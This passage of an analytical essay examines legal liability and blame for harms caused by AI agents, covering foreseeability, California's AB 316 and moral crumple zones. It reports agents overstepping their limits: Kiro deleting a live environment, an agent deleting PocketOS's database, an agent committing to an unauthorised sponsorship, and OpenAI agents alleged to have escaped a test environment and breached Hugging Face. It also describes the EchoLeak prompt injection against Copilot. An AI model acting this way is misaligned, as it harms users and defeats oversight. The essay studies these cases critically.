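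The pharmacy's log for that morning would contain 2,000 entries reading "live record used" and no mention of a limit. The case with the strongest excuse is therefore the one where the log shows the least sign of an excuse. The evidence for it would be in the database company's records, and for that company the fault would probably not count as an environmental limit.

### Causes in the agent, around it and in its behaviour

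*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives investigators a more detailed way to sort causes that has three categories.

System factors come from how people built the agent and stay the same wherever it runs. They include its training data, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are conditions of a particular deployment or task, such as vague instructions, a web page with false information or a tool the agent cannot reach. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term does not imply a human-like mind. System and contextual factors give rise to these errors.

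Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant reveal confidential data, a security flaw known as *EchoLeak*. The email was a contextual factor, and the lack of an effective filter was a system factor. Copilot's cognitive error was either failing to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognising them and obeying anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which from public information.

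A deployer could easily misuse these categories. One of the paper's examples of a contextual factor is a rate limit that keeps a customer service agent from looking up a customer's orders, so the agent gives generic advice. By that reasoning, the pharmacy's limit is contextual too, in the same category as a stranger's malicious email. The excessive access that let an agent delete PocketOS's database would also be contextual, although people at PocketOS and its hosting company had arranged it. "Contextual" means that a condition is outside the agent, and a deployer can control much of what is outside its agent.

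Ezell and colleagues accept that system and contextual factors can be hard to separate. Their example is a reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour during training. It is part of the system, but it also expresses the goal of the task. They advise putting such a factor in whichever category is more useful for finding a fix, or in both. This is sensible for preventing further accidents but less suitable for settling responsibility, because the deployer and the injured person would each prefer the category that helps their case.

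The scheme also has no separate category for management. Ezell and colleagues drew on an aviation system that sorts causes into four levels, including organisational influences and unsafe supervision. An engineer's decision to close an alert without acting on it would fit under unsafe supervision. In the three-part scheme for agents, an investigator would have to describe that decision by its effect on the software.

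The paper is more helpful on evidence. It matches each kind of record to the factors it can reveal, in three groups:

| Records | Examples | Use in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside information, chain of thought, actions, outputs of the scaffolding | Show each refusal and what the agent did next |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, settings, exact model version, a way to run the system again | Show the rule about using the copy and let investigators test other settings |
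| Tool information | Version, available actions, access requirements, errors, whose login details the agent used | Show that the database refused requests and on what terms it could be used |

Ezell and colleagues propose including basic, non-sensitive details in every incident report. Developers and deployers would keep the fuller records and give them to investigators on request.

These records would show clearly how the agent responded and fairly clearly who could have changed the limit. They would probably not show what a higher limit cost or why the head of IT rejected it. For that, an investigator would need the pharmacy's contracts, budgets and emails, which are not agent logs.

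### Bugs as natural hazards

People treated software faults as part of nature before AI agents existed. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. She revisited them with other researchers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

One barrier is "many hands": so many people contribute to a system that nobody can easily say who was at fault for a failure. Another is ownership without liability, as when a company claims all rights to its software but uses its terms of service to disclaim every duty. The other two bear directly on the shield argument. People in the industry called bugs inevitable, even "natural hazards" of any large system, so nobody had to answer for them. People also blamed the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting,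 and once they had that explanation they stopped looking for the people responsible.

Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has made it more plausible to claim that errors are inevitable. If an ordinary program adds up a bill wrongly, somebody can find and correct the mistake. A model that learns from examples will get some cases wrong even if its developers did everything well, and experts might call this a feature of the method. Training also involves chance. Feeding a model the same examples in a different order can change how well it detects tumours.

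Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it makes 600 mistakes in 10,000 scans, the engineers can say that it is working as promised, which treats the 6% error rate as a fixed property of the machine. But people decided that 94% was good enough, and presumably also whether a doctor would check the results. Cooper and colleagues add that a company can switch between excuses, calling a mistake a bug if nobody accepts that it fell within the expected error rate, or the reverse.

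A mathematical limit can still leave a design choice. Northpointe sold software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and journalists reported in 2016 that the software was biased. The company replied that different definitions of fairness conflict and that its software met one of them. The conflict is mathematical, so Northpointe could not have removed it. But someone still had to choose which definition the software would satisfy, and that choice affected defendants.

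Deployers of AI agents cannot currently buy a language model that never makes mistakes, so some error rate is an environmental limit. How much damage a mistake can do before somebody notices is much more often a design choice.

What counts as inevitable also changes over time. As tools for finding bugs improved, some faults that had seemed inevitable became signs of careless work. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers could have dismissed unfair predictions as inherent in machine learning, but many worked to reduce the unfairness. A deployer's excuse that nobody could have prevented a certain kind of failure may therefore weaken as tools and methods improve.

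Cooper and colleagues also extend the idea of a scapegoat to people. They observe that makers of robots and self-driving cars avoid liability by blaming environmental factors or accusing the human user of misusing the product, and they cite Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature. Users do sometimes misuse products, so the accusation needs checking against what the product allowed and encouraged.

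### The AWS Kiro dispute

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running system it was working on. The outage lasted 13 hours.

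According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Employees also described an earlier incident involving another Amazon tool, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The problem was a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a command typed by hand. The outage had affected one service, the spending tracker Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely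 false".

Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling AI's involvement a "coincidence".

Amazon's case is reasonable, because a role that could not delete a live system would have prevented the outage whatever Kiro did, just as a narrower token would have saved PocketOS's database. Permissions are easier to correct than a model's judgement, so an engineer looking for the best fix would start there. By blaming a setting, Amazon also accepted that its own people had control over the cause, and it did not claim that the outage was unavoidable.

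The best argument for the newspaper's account is that an agent may be more likely than a person to cause harm with the same access. A person with the same role could have deleted the system, but most engineers asked for a small change would not have considered it. If a person with too much access destroyed a live system once in 100,000 tasks and an agent did so once in 1,000, the same misconfigured role would be 100 times as dangerous when an agent used it, and the agent's involvement would not be a coincidence. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no rates.

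Calling the incident "user error" also ends the inquiry early. The user was an AWS engineer, and the permissions were broader than somebody at AWS expected. We can't tell from those facts who assigned the role, who should have reviewed it or who decided that changes made with an agent did not need a second approver. According to Engadget, Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80% of staff to use Kiro every week and were tracking progress. That goal makes it harder to treat the engineer's reliance on Kiro as a purely personal decision, though it was not an instruction to skip safeguards.

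The two accounts disagree over whether the error was "AI" or "user", but in both, an agent acted with more access than it needed because people at Amazon had set it up that way. Kiro's default of asking first strengthens this point, since the agent could act unattended only if somebody approved the action or changed the setting. It makes little difference to a customer who lost access to Cost Explorer whether Amazon's engineer or its agent was at fault.

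Outside engineers also saw access as the main issue. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the software engineer Kyler Middleton said that neither people nor AI tools should generally have that much access to live systems without peer review. According to the article, Amazon had neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the system.

After the outage, Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so the safeguard was at least feasible. But it would be unfair to treat a repair as an admission of fault. American federal courts do not let juries infer negligence from repairs made after an accident, because that would discourage companies from making them. The courts can admit a repair as evidence that the defendant had control or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that point.

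Later developments at Amazon support the same conclusion, though more weakly. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026) described an agent that diagnoses faults in Kiro's own live systems. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read information, and the team can require approval for the rest, about 31 calls in 1,000. Diagnosis involves fewer changes than the work Kiro was doing in December, so approving actions in that work would have taken longer. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported that in December 2026 AWS previewed a way to give each agent its own identity. AWS could therefore change the practice of treating an agent as an extension of its operator, although this doesn't prove that a ready-made alternative existed a year earlier.

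Public records of the outage shift the blame the other way, towards the agent. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". But the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and Amazon blamed overly broad permissions. If the role permitted the deletion, the access controls had authorised it, whether or not anyone intended that.

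The records that would settle most of this include Kiro's log with any requests for approval, the history of the role, and the rule on second approvals as it stood in December. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wrote an internal review of the outage, but the public has seen only the company's summary of the cause.

The software engineer Alexey Grigorev gave a fuller account of a similar failure. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a small setup mistake on his new laptop led the coding agent Claude Code to treat his live website as something it could safely delete. Grigorev blamed himself rather than the laptop or the agent, writing that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed safety checks by letting it make the changes from start to finish. His account therefore includes who decided how freely the agent could act, although an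 individual can admit this more easily than a company with customers and shareholders.

Amazon faced the question again in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit its shopping website in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, somebody deleted the reference before managers were due to discuss it. The deletion could have been a correction, since Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI, or it could have removed an inconvenient cause. An outsider cannot tell which without knowing who made the change and why.

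Amazon said the one incident happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". In another public comment, which Nolan quotes, it called the cause unrelated to AI and said its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. The two comments are hard to reconcile, because an agent gave the advice. But in them Amazon identified an old wiki page that somebody could have updated and a system that somebody could have built to contain the damage.

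## Foreseeability and the claim that the AI acted on its own

Amazon traced the Kiro outage to its own permissions, but another company might argue that its agent acted on its own, or that nobody could have predicted what it did. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and a detailed log can make that argument look stronger than it is.

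### Where foreseeability comes into a negligence claim

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated that kind of harm. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that an injured person in an American court must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused the injury, that the connection was close enough for the law to recognise (proximate cause), and that there was an injury. Courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause.

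A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, so a claim that fails at this stage never reaches a jury. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured a bystander some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her. Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from the question of duty. Most states have kept it, and some, including New York, look closely at the facts of each case.

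A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached a duty of care. It considers how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, and what precautions the defendant could have taken, much as in Learned Hand's formula. Breach depends on the risk the defendant created rather than the outcome. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they created the same risks.

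To decide proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail if the type of injury, the chain of events or the person injured was too unexpected. But courts can accept even strange chains of events as foreseeable. In one old case, a collision derailed a railway engine, which sped around a circular track and injured a passenger in a second crash. The court held that the injury was foreseeable.

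The pharmacy would struggle to contest any of this. It plainly owes its patients a duty of care, and an outdated record creates an obvious risk of a wrong dose, which is what the 28 patients got. The developer of the pharmacy's language model would have more room to argue, since it may never have heard of the pharmacy.

### How detail makes an accident look unprecedented

Abungu imagines a hospital whose agent schedules operations. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer says the mistake came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that nobody could have predicted. The family says a scheduling agent put a patient in the wrong place on a schedule. Both descriptions are true, and Abungu argues that the result may depend on which one the court adopts.

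A log naturally supports the developer's version because it records the particular steps the agent took. This can be misleading. Suppose an agent makes ten choices during a task, with five equally likely options each time. It then has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, equally likely routes. If 19,500 of them end with the agent deleting live data, the chance of a deletion is about one in 500.

After a deletion, the log contains only the route the agent took, and the chance of that exact route was one in 9.8 million. The deployer can truthfully call that sequence extremely unlikely, although anyone running 500 such tasks should have expected about one deletion. Recording twice as many choices, each with five options, would lower the chance to one in 95 trillion without making the agent any safer.

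This result is awkward for anyone who wants better logs, since Nian and colleagues' framework rewards detail. The solution is to keep the detail and add records of other runs. Logs of thousands of runs show how often agents end up deleting things or nearly do, which can't be learned from the steps recorded in one run. The pharmacy's alert on 19 May is useful for the same reason.

### How general is too general

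An injured person has the opposite temptation, which is to describe the harm so broadly that anyone would have expected it. The PocketOS deletion can be described at several levels:

| Description of the harm | Would a reasonable company have expected it? | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An agent fixing a login mismatch in a test system found a token in an unrelated file, guessed that a storage volume belonged to the test system and deleted it | Probably not | Hard to name in advance |
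| An agent with delete rights deleted data | Yes | A narrower token, a confirmation step or separate backups |
| Software harmed a business | Yes, always | None, short of not using software |

If courts accepted descriptions like the last one, every accident would count as foreseeable. A defendant could still argue that it had been careful, but not that an accident was too strange to be its responsibility.

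One way to choose how much detail to include in a description of the harm is to leave out anything that would not have changed whether the missing precaution worked. A token limited to web domains would have stopped the agent from deleting the volume, whatever the agent had guessed and wherever it had found the token. Those details are therefore irrelevant to whether PocketOS or its hosting company should have foreseen a deletion, though they may help engineers understand the agent.

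This approach also excludes some harms. Suppose yesterday's copy of the pharmacy's database contained the right dose for a patient but an old address, and the courier slipped on icy steps there. Using the copy helped cause the fall, but the reason to avoid old prescription records is that the medicine may be wrong, and a courier can slip at any address. The fall fits the description "the agent's mistake led to an injury" but not "a patient got the wrong medicine from an outdated record." A court could reasonably reject the courier's claim against the pharmacy while accepting the patients' claims.

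The approach doesn't settle every case, because the parties can disagree about which precaution was missing. A developer might say that the only way to prevent the hospital's scheduling error was to predict that exact interaction. The family might reply that any change affecting a critical patient should have required a doctor's approval. If the family is right, the cause of the agent's mistake matters much less.

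### Abungu's argument for a broad duty

Abungu would resolve the disagreement about description mainly at the duty stage, by having courts treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may injure people through misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction. The heart patient's family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error to establish a duty. A jury would then decide whether the developer had been careful and whether the error was too remote.

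This would make the most difference in states such as New York, where a judge might otherwise dismiss the claim before a jury heard it. Kentucky's courts abandoned a similarly detailed approach partly because judges were dismissing too many cases. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska already presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it. The developer of a hospital agent might argue that liability would hold back useful medical technology. Abungu would accept such arguments only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security.

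The argument for favouring injured people is that developers chose to make agents hard to predict. They could have used simpler methods that people can follow, such as decision trees, but preferred the accuracy and range of large neural networks. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" and argues that a developer should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability it created. Abungu also rejects the reply that every company builds models this way, since courts have often found that an industry's normal practice was not careful enough.

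The claim that developers chose opacity is only partly convincing. Nobody knows how to build a decision tree that can do what a modern agent does, so the alternative was usually a much less capable product or none at all. That loss counts heavily against the alternative under the test for a design choice. Developers had less drastic ways to handle an unpredictable model, such as testing it in hospitals' conditions, warning customers about its mistakes or requiring approval for dangerous actions. Abungu's conclusion could rest on those choices without assuming that an equally capable and fully understandable model was available.

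Another objection, to relaxing foreseeability at all, comes from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating. They argue that people can't take precautions against harms they can't anticipate, so making them pay for such harms is unlikely to make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter to breach and proximate cause, and that helping injured people get a hearing is worthwhile in itself. Developers might also respond by taking general precautions.

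The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers. It would help the pharmacy's patients sue the company behind the model but not the pharmacy, and it would not help PocketOS recover lost business. It also does not change how courts decide proximate cause, because Abungu thinks juries already treat both sides fairly there. That may be optimistic, since an unexpected chain of events can defeat a claim at that stage, and a lawyer with a detailed log could make the same argument then. Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu discusses, would have judges take a broad view of foreseeability at the proximate cause stage too.

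### What California's AB 316 bars

Under AB 316, now California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

Air Canada made the best-known attempt at this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), quotes the BBC's account of the case. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he had not applied before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees, reasoning that a company is responsible for the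 information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

The committee knew of no case in which this kind of defence had succeeded, so AB 316 bars an argument that was already weak. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system. They wanted defendants to be able to argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and the law expressly allows all three. It does not change the injured person's burden of proof.

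Most arguments that a deployer could make from its log therefore survive:

| Argument | Allowed under AB 316? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent did this by itself" | No | Nothing further |
| "Nobody could have foreseen this" | Yes | How generally the court describes the harm |
| "The rate limit caused this" | Yes, as evidence of causation | Who set the limit and what the agent did on reaching it |
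| "The developer's model was faulty" | Yes, as evidence of another's fault | What the developer did wrong and what the deployer knew |
| "We took reasonable care" | Yes | What precautions the deployer took before the accident |

A defendant can reword the barred argument as a permitted one. "The agent decided to delete the database" sounds like an autonomy defence, but the same log could also support the statement "In 10,000 earlier runs, the agent never tried to delete anything", which is evidence about foreseeability. A judge would have to let the jury hear that evidence while preventing jurors from concluding that the agent is to blame instead of the company.

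The law may still be useful when several parties share the fault. It lets a defendant point to the fault of "any other person or entity", and an agent is presumably neither. A jury could then divide responsibility among a pharmacy, a database company and a developer, but could not assign 40% of it to the agent. If it could, the patients would have nobody to collect that share from.

### An employee's frolic and an agent's departure

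Employers must usually pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. Suppose the pharmacy's courier knocks someone down after turning off the route for a coffee. Courts would probably call this a detour, a small departure from the job, and hold the pharmacy liable. If the courier had driven to the coast to spend the day with friends, the trip would be a frolic, a departure so large that the courier was no longer working for the pharmacy, and the pharmacy would not have to pay.

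Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies this distinction to agents and makes the log the main evidence for it. Courts would look at the particular step that did the harm and ask four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Do the recorded sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and the permissions it had?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible action, without confirmation?

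One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the New York Times, the agent agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The man told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao does not treat the sponsorship as a frolic because it was a means to the goal the man had set.

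Yao instead compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. The hirer sets the result but not the method, and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility could therefore fall on the developer, tool provider or deployer that let the agent commit money without a spending limit or a confirmation step. The user would be partly responsible if he had knowingly given the agent authority to make payments.

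An AI agent is on a frolic only if it pursues a new goal that nothing in the log connects to what the user wanted. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that drifts, unprompted, into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. The user would bear no responsibility, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

The comparison with employees is useful because it focuses on what people authorised. It is weaker on liability, because an AI agent can't be sued, unlike a courier who leaves their route for their own reasons. The analogy therefore works only if liability moves to another party, as Yao proposes. Otherwise, people would owe less for the harm an agent caused the further it strayed from what they had authorised.

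Even with that rule, a company that uses another company's agent would have a reason to present an accident as a frolic. In California, that argument comes close to the defence that AB 316 bars. The company could probably argue that the developer was at fault for building an agent that drifted, but not that the drift itself excuses the company. Yao offers a partial answer in discussing another case, in which an operator reportedly let a coding agent write blog posts without review, and the agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs.

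The PocketOS case shows why the question about permissions can be hard to answer from a log. The token allowed the agent to delete the volume, but nobody had meant to give the agent that power. Railway's records could show what the token allowed and when the agent used it, but not what PocketOS believed it had authorised.

The method has a larger gap in the pharmacy case, where the agent never departed from its task. It followed a rule that people had left in place after permission to use the copy expired. An investigator who looked only for the point where the agent went wrong would find nothing and might clear the pharmacy.

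Another problem, according to Yao, is that the company most likely to face a claim often controls the log. Yao proposes letting courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or selective.

### The phantom agent

Another proposal concerns when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. This matters less for negligence than for claims such as fraud, where a company might say that none of its employees meant to deceive anyone. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper on the subject by Daniel Gervais and John Nay for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. Gervais and Nay call AI systems "phantom" agents because they cannot bear legal responsibility even though their actions affect people's legal rights.

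One proposal separates an agent's legal status from the question of who answers for its conduct. Courts already infer people's intentions from what they do, and they treat companies as having intentions even though a company has no mind. Similarly, a court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a developer, deployer or user, without making the agent a legal person.

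Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to do this:

- how far the agent's actions went beyond what a person had directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- how risky the setting was and how vulnerable the people in it were

Both papers examine the gap between what a person asked for and what the agent did. For Yao, a large enough gap shifts liability from the user to the developer. For Gervais and Nay, the gap helps a court decide whether to treat the conduct as intentional, but someone is still responsible for it. Yao's method also depends more on the log of a single run. A log could help a court assess the first two of Gervais and Nay's factors, but the court would need design documents to learn whether a company had built its product to win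 trust.

Yao's approach is better for dividing fault, since a court can't work out how much the user, deployer and developer should each pay from a broad finding that agents sometimes misbehave. Gervais and Nay's approach is more useful where a claim requires intent and no person had any. Neither set of questions is yet a recognised legal test.

Existing law may handle some of these cases without a new test. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a family sued the company over the death of a 14-year-old who had used its chatbot. A federal court in Florida let several claims proceed, based partly on allegations about the product's design and what was foreseeable. The court did not decide whether those allegations were true, and it did not need to treat the chatbot as a person.

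Lee and colleagues, lawyers at Jones Walker, advise defendants that showing how they limited an agent's authority is more useful than blaming its autonomy. They recommend keeping records of permissions, tests, approvals and the settings in force at the time.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because the company's agents got out of a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, not negligence, so the court may not apply the tests of duty, breach and proximate cause. But much of the argument is about foreseeability.

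The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the description of the AI as "rogue". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them without proper oversight in an environment with flaws they could exploit. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The company allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

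*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". The agents used stolen login details and found a previously unknown security flaw. Nobody could have listed those steps in advance, but California alleges that OpenAI's models were known to be able to find new flaws. If so, the discovery of one was an example of a known danger, and the attack could have been foreseeable in kind even though its details were unprecedented.

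The allegations vary in how well they support this. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which shows that it knew of the general danger. But courts should be cautious about relying on such warnings, because companies might respond by publishing fewer. The signs that agents had already escaped would be much better evidence, if California can prove that OpenAI saw them or should have. The complaint also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents bear on what was foreseeable in July only if they happened earlier.

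OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

The point about other labs has some support. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit by several non-profit groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. But a problem that every lab has identified is foreseeable. The argument could help OpenAI show that it was as careful as its competitors, though a court might find that none of them was careful enough.

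The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state had served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in late September. The state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

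California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the alleged conduct. Attorney General Rob Bonta was still setting out the allegations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet, so the claim that the attack was foreseeable remains unproven.

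## Moral crumple zones and the shifting of blame

California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI agent for a harm, but the company can still blame a person. The easiest person to find in the agent's log is often the employee who approved the harmful action. That employee may deserve the blame, or may be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

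*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen accidentally or intentionally.

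### Scapegoats, responsibility gaps and real mistakes

A scapegoat is usually someone whom others choose to blame for their own failings. Elish describes a moral crumple zone as "more than" a scapegoat because it can result solely from how a system divides work between people and machines. Suppose a machine officially counts as working properly if it hands control to a person in time. Any accident after the handover will then look like that person's failure, even if nobody set out to blame them.

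A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, because nobody could control or predict what the machine did. In a moral crumple zone, somebody further from the accident deserves some of the blame, such as the designer of a control panel or a manager who ignored a warning. Compensating the victims may be the best anyone can do about a responsibility gap, but in a crumple zone, an investigator who keeps looking will find other people who should explain what they did.

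Operators can make real mistakes and still be a moral crumple zone. In March 1979, a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of one critical water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, and they got it wrong because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

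A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". A Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error". The error was real, but the headline left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

Elish also describes operators who escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could learn of the malfunction only from patients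 who felt pain.

### What a case has to show

The usual conditions for moral blame are knowledge and control. Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI, adds that the person must have been free to decide. Ignorance does not excuse people who kept themselves uninformed, so an approver who had time to read the relevant facts on the screen but did not could still be to blame.

Elish gives no checklist, but her definition and examples imply that a case should meet four conditions:

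- The operator lacked some of the information, power or freedom needed to prevent the harm.
- Somebody else had at least as much control over the conditions that led to it.
- The operator received more blame than their share of control justified.
- That blame drew attention away from the technology or from the people who designed and managed it.

The first two conditions concern the system, and an investigator can check them before anything goes wrong. The other two concern how people reacted. A badly designed approval screen therefore creates a risk of a moral crumple zone, but one exists only once somebody is unfairly blamed.

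### Objections to the concept

Elish does not explain how much control a person needs before it is fair to blame them. Without some standard, almost any operator who faces criticism could claim to be in a crumple zone, as one of her own examples shows. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published records of its self-driving cars' accidents, which the company and the press almost always attributed to human drivers. A surprising number were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have been more cautious than other drivers expected, which would put the drivers behind them in a crumple zone. She may be right, but she has no direct evidence, and a driver who keeps a safe distance can usually stop behind a cautious car.

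Her method also has limits. She chose well-known accidents and relied mainly on news coverage, much of it American, to judge where the blame fell. She acknowledges that she studied public perception rather than legal liability, though she expects perceptions to influence the law.

Blame can also be useful. A US aviation rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and gives that pilot final authority over it. This leaves little doubt about who decides in an emergency and gives pilots a reason to stay alert. Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. But she criticizes the term "human error" because it generally refers to an operator's mistake and leaves out designers' mistakes.

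Sometimes blame falls on the machine instead. In the PocketOS case, many readers learned more about the agent's confession than about the token or the backups. Lasser-Chere and colleagues, who warn of "responsibility laundering", would call this a moral crumple zone too. They are right that blaming an agent can protect a company. But an important part of Elish's idea is that the blame is unfair to the operator, who can lose a job over it. Calling this a crumple zone leaves that out, because an agent loses nothing when people blame it.

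### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was travelling from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The pilots controlled the Airbus A330 through computers, which normally overrode any action that would make the aircraft stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. If the computers lacked information they needed, they switched to a mode called alternate law, which did not have this protection.

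Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to alternate law. The captain had left the cockpit, so two co-pilots were at the controls. Elish notes that both were relatively young and had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor the systems more than they fly by hand.

One of the co-pilots pulled back on his control stick, which raised the nose. A synthetic voice announced "STALL". Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept pulling back. The other pilot tried to take over, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Neither realised this, because a pilot on this aircraft could not feel the other's movements through the controls.

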